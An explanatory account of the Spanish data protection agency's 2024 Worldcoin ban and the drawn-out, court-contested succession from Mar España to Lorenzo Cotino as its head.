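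The Worldcoin Foundation objected that the agency was bypassing the GDPR's procedures. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator's ban in court* quotes the foundation's data protection officer, Jannick Preiwisch, who complained that the measure applied only to Spain and not to the wider EU. It did, but article 66 of the GDPR allows such national measures in exceptional situations, so the dispute was over whether this situation was exceptional enough.

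Tools for Humanity asked the Audiencia Nacional to suspend the order immediately. It argued that the ban would cause irreparable damage in Spain and worldwide, and that only Bavaria could act. On 11 March the court refused. In its press release, the Audiencia Nacional (2024) explained that the public interest in protecting personal data outweighed the company's mainly economic interest. The company could receive compensation if it later won, and a ban of three months at most would not stop it from returning to Spain.

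The judges accepted the agency's competence only for the purposes of the urgent request and left the merits of the case open. The ruling was therefore narrower than the press release's headline, which describes it as backing the agency's order, and the agency's later statement that the court had endorsed the order.

Shortly before the three months ended, the company made a legally binding commitment not to resume activity in Spain until the end of the year or until Bavaria reached a final decision. AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024) adds that the company had meanwhile announced age checks and a way for people to delete their iris code. These changes addressed two of the main complaints and followed the Spanish order, although investigations elsewhere may also have prompted them.

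The Bavarian authority announced its decision on 19 December 2024, four days before the cabinet ended España's appointment. It found that the project had breached the GDPR. According to Reuters' *Worldcoin must delete all iris scan data, watchdog says*, the AEPD said the company now had to delete all the iris data it had collected since the project began. The company said it would appeal.

The decision supports España's judgement that something was wrong with the project. It does not settle whether she was right to act before Bavaria did, but without the order and the commitment that followed, the company could have kept scanning people in Spain for another nine months.

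## The delayed succession and Lorenzo Cotino's appointment

España's four-year term ended in July 2019, but the agency did not get a new head until February 2025, so she was still leading it when she signed the Worldcoin order in March 2024. Parliament had changed how the agency's head was chosen, the government took two and a half years to set the detailed rules, and its first attempt to use the new method ended in the Supreme Court.

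### Staying on after the term

The 2018 data protection law took effect in December 2018, when España had about seven months left in her term. Under its first transitional provision, the director in office stayed under the old rules, and the new method of appointment applied once that term expired. The decree that ended her appointment on 23 December 2024, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, cites only this provision.

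Because of the provision, the new rules governed the choice of her successor. It is less clear how it entitled her to more than five further years in office, and the decree does not explain this. She had no second term and, in practice, stayed because nobody had replaced her. At a hearing recorded by the Congreso de los Diputados (2025), Socialist and Vox deputies said she had served on an interim basis since 2019, and a Partido Popular deputy also spoke of her time as acting director.

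The delay matters for the agency's independence. A fixed term protects a director because the government can cut it short only on a few grounds. Once the term has expired, the government can end the appointment at any time, and it also controls when the search for a successor begins. There is no sign that any minister used this to pressure España, but the independence of a regulator that supervises ministries should not depend on ministers' restraint.

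The Vox deputy Flores Juberías worried instead that nobody brings the same drive to a job once their mandate has lapsed. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't describe España's agency well, since the ChatGPT investigation, the age-verification design and the Worldcoin order all date from 2023 and 2024. Moro Almaraz, of the Partido Popular, was more sympathetic. She had watched the agency deal with the pandemic under an acting director, and recalled that it had sometimes despaired at not being consulted beforehand.

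### How the new method works

Before the 2018 law, the minister chose the agency's head from the Advisory Council. The law replaced this with a competition for two posts, president and deputy, open to people of recognised professional competence, particularly in data protection.

The Ministry of Justice publishes an open call for candidates for president and deputy. A selection committee assesses the applicants' merit, capacity, competence and suitability, and proposes the best candidates. The cabinet decides on its proposal and sends it to Congress with a report justifying the choice. Congress's Justice Committee hears the candidates and votes on whether to ratify them. Ratification requires a three-fifths majority or, failing that, an absolute majority in an immediate second vote, with support from at least two parliamentary groups. The president and deputy serve five-year terms and can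 be reappointed once.

The law did not specify who would do the assessing. According to *Notas de jurisprudencia contencioso-administrativa* (Font i Llovet, Galán Galán and colleagues, 2022), the Council of State addressed this omission in February 2021 by telling the government that the agency's new statute had to set out a transparent procedure. It classed the objection as essential, arguing that the GDPR treats transparency and legal certainty in appointments as a condition of a regulator's autonomy.

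The government complied, and the June 2021 statute provides for the selection committee. España's term had ended almost two years earlier.

### The pact of October 2021

On 14 October 2021 the Socialist-led government and the Partido Popular, the main opposition party, announced a deal to renew several constitutional bodies. The deal also covered the posts of president and deputy at the AEPD. The names for the agency were public by 21 October, four weeks before the open call for candidates appeared in the official gazette on 18 November.

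According to Flores Juberías, the parties had agreed on Belén Cardona as president and Borja Adsuara as deputy. Cardona was a professor of labour law and a senior official in the justice department of the Socialist-led Valencian government. Adsuara was a digital law consultant who had held posts under Partido Popular governments. Flores Juberías called both respected professionals, but pointed out that each had worked for governments of the party that proposed them. He said the same of España.

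The first formal challenge came from Hay Derecho, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for the rule of law. On 16 December 2021 its president, Ignacio Gomá Lanzón, signed an administrative appeal against the terms of the call. The Ministerio de Justicia summarised his objections in its reply:

- Applicants needed only two years' experience in data protection, while the legal expert on the selection committee needed ten.
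- Experience in transparency counted as a merit, although neither the law nor the statute mentioned it.
- There was no points scale for comparing candidates.
- Political appointees had too much weight on the selection committee.
- Interviews could take place by video, which in his view gave too little protection against favouritism.
- The selection committee could put forward up to three names for a post, while the statute provided for one.

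On 10 January 2022 the justice minister, Pilar Llop, refused to suspend the process while the ministry considered the appeal. She argued that the foundation had not shown what irreparable harm would follow, and that a delay would hurt the people who had applied on time. Her decision did not resolve the objections themselves.

On 22 February the cabinet sent Congress two lists of three candidates, which appear in BOE's *Orden JUS/133/2022, de 26 de febrero* (2022). The candidates for president were Cardona, Leonardo Cervera Navas and Ricard Martínez Martínez. Those for deputy were Adsuara, José Ignacio González González and Pilar Aránzazu Herráez López. Each list was in alphabetical order, which put the name from the pact first.

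### The Supreme Court steps in

Two of the three candidates for president sued in the Supreme Court on 14 March 2022. Flores Juberías attributed the challenge to Martínez, and the other claimant was presumably Cervera, since Cardona had no reason to sue. Both relied on the constitutional right to equal access to public office, and one also argued that the pact violated the agency's independence.

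The claimants first asked for an emergency suspension, which the court can order without hearing the other side. The court refused on 16 March because they had waited almost two weeks after the lists appeared in the gazette and there was no sign that Congress was about to vote. But the judges agreed to hear the government quickly on an ordinary suspension, which they granted on 21 March.

The government's lawyers had argued that the case was inadmissible because the cabinet's decision was only a step towards an appointment and could not be challenged separately, and because the claimant had no standing. The judges rejected both arguments. The decision had closed the selection stage, and only ratification remained. Congress could in theory refuse to ratify, but the law does not let it choose among candidates, so the cabinet could not present its lists as options for Congress to choose from.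 Nobody disputed the terms of the pact or the two parties' majority in the chamber.

The court also considered whether a suspension would harm the public interest, a common reason for letting a government decision stand until judgment. It held that the public interest lay in following the new selection procedure and that departing from it would do serious harm.

Judges are usually reluctant to grant a suspension on the grounds that a claim looks strong, since that comes close to deciding the case early. They made an exception here because the pact was common knowledge and no party denied it. The two political parties had chosen the president and deputy well before anyone could apply, so the competition that followed was only a formality.

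The court tied this to independence. EU law requires data protection authorities to be fully independent and their members to be appointed through a transparent procedure, but it leaves the details to each country. Spain had chosen a strict procedure, replacing direct appointment by the government with an open competition. That reform would have changed very little if party leaders could settle the result beforehand. The judges added that the agency's reputation in Spain and Europe would suffer more if they let the appointments go ahead and later had to remove the new president and deputy.

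The government's lawyers conceded the claim before the final judgment, number 608/2022 of 24 May, and the public prosecutor did not object. The court annulled the cabinet's decision, repeating that there had been a "mere appearance" of a process. Gamero Casado (2022) reproduces the passage in *Tribunal Supremo*.

The Socialists and the Partido Popular negotiated before the competition, which left the other applicants with no real chance, however good they were, so noyb was right to call the renewal "visibly politicised". The law does practically oblige parties to negotiate, because it requires votes from at least two parliamentary groups, but it puts that negotiation after the competition, when the selection committee has assessed a candidate.

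The ruling had an odd side effect. It kept in office a director whom the government had chosen by the old, direct method.

### The slow restart

The judgment did not settle where the process should restart, so the government's lawyers asked the court. On 14 September 2022, the court ordered it to restart from the call for applications, with a new period to apply. The court also ruled that the cabinet could send Congress only one name for each post, as Hay Derecho had argued nine months earlier.

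The government did not reopen the competition until 12 July 2024. BOE's *Orden PJC/720/2024, de 12 de julio* (2024) does not explain the 22-month gap, but it cites a procedural ruling of 26 June 2024, which suggests that the restart followed a prompt from the court.

España served 65 months beyond her term, and the lawsuits account for little of that time. Only ten weeks passed between the first filing and the final judgment. About 22 of the 65 months passed before the new statute existed, and another 22 passed between the court's instructions on how to restart the process and the restart itself. The government could have shortened both periods.

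Candidates had ten working days to apply. Flores Juberías counted ten men and three women who did. The minister, Félix Bolaños, did not name the selection committee's members until 17 October 2024, in a ministerial order. The secretary of state for justice chaired the committee. The other members were the ministry's under-secretary, a Supreme Court judge, the head of the Basque data protection authority and a former director of the judiciary's documentation centre. A senior government lawyer acted as secretary.

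Two of the five members, including the chair, therefore held senior posts in the ministry that ran the competition. Hay Derecho's complaint about political appointees still had some merit, though the ministry's officials were now a minority.

### España's removal and a change of deputy

España was still signing staff appointments as director on 11 November 2024, according to BOE (2024). On 23 December the cabinet ended her appointment, thanked her for her services, and proposed Lorenzo Cotino Hueso as president and Antonio Troncoso Reigada as deputy. BOE's *Orden PJC/28/2025, de 21 de enero* (2025) made the proposal official a month later. Troncoso was a professor of constitutional law at the University of Cádiz and had run Madrid's former regional data protection agency, according to Iberian Lawyer's *Lorenzo Cotino nominated head of Spain's Data Protection Agency*.

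The timing is hard to understand. The government had kept España in office for more than five years because it had no successor, then removed her before Congress had heard from a candidate to replace her. This left the agency without a director or president for nine weeks.

Olga Pérez Sanjuán, the deputy director general for data inspection, stood in. BOE's *Resolución de 31 de enero de 2025* (2025) shows her signing in the president's place under the 2018 law, and she probably did so for the whole interval. She was already in charge of inspection when the agency reorganised its departments in 2022 (BOE, 2022).

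Troncoso then withdrew. Congress treated both nominations as lapsed, so the cabinet had to submit a new pair on 4 February 2025, keeping Cotino and replacing Troncoso with Francisco Pérez Bes, a lawyer specialising in digital matters.

Troncoso's reason for withdrawing is not publicly known. BOE's *Orden PJC/110/2025, de 5 de febrero* (2025) mentions only the withdrawal. Sierra Caballero, a deputy for the left-wing alliance Sumar, told the Justice Committee that his group would have liked to consider Troncoso because of his experience in public management. He also criticised poor communication with the candidates and poor coordination with Congress. Moro Almaraz agreed that communication had been poor, and remarked that the government and Congress sometimes expect everyone to appear, as deputies do, at less than a day's notice. These problems may have contributed to Troncoso's decision, but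 neither deputy said they had.

### The vote of 19 February 2025

The Justice Committee heard Cotino and Pérez Bes on 19 February and voted the same afternoon. Every group that spoke praised their qualifications, although Sumar regretted that both posts were going to men. In the first vote, 19 members voted in favour and 14 abstained, which left the candidates four votes short of the 23 needed for a three-fifths majority. The second vote had the same result, which met the lower threshold of 19.

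Vox had announced that it would not vote because the other groups had refused to talk to it, so the abstentions probably came from the Partido Popular. Moro Almaraz complained that nobody had talked to her party about the appointments either. In 2021 the two largest parties had agreed on the names before the competition opened. The procedure was much cleaner in 2025, but the new president took office with only the minimum number of votes required.

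The agency announced the appointments on 26 February in *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso and Francisco Pérez Bes, appointed president and deputy* (AEPD, 2025). Cotino is a professor of constitutional law at the University of Valencia, where he had taught for thirty years. He was also a part-time judge in administrative cases at the region's high court from 2000 to 2019, and a member of the region's transparency council. He has written widely on privacy and transparency, and advised the Spanish administration on complying with the EU's AI Act. Unlike España, Cotino came to the agency as a data protection specialist, but his management experience was mostly in university research projects.

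Pérez Bes's experience makes up for some of that. He was secretary general of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, from 2014 to 2019, and handled its budget, staff and legal affairs. He then became a partner in a digital law consultancy.

Cotino told the deputies that España had "left the ceiling very high". His programme started out much like hers of 2015, since he too did not want people to see the agency as an obstacle to innovation, but he put more emphasis on AI. The agency already supervises any use of personal data in AI systems, and he expected the AI Act to give it more work on facial recognition and on police and border controls. He was still president in June 2026, when ElHuffPost reported his remarks on Spain's record number of fines.

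There is no reliable public record of what España has done since December 2024, including whether she has taken another civil service post.
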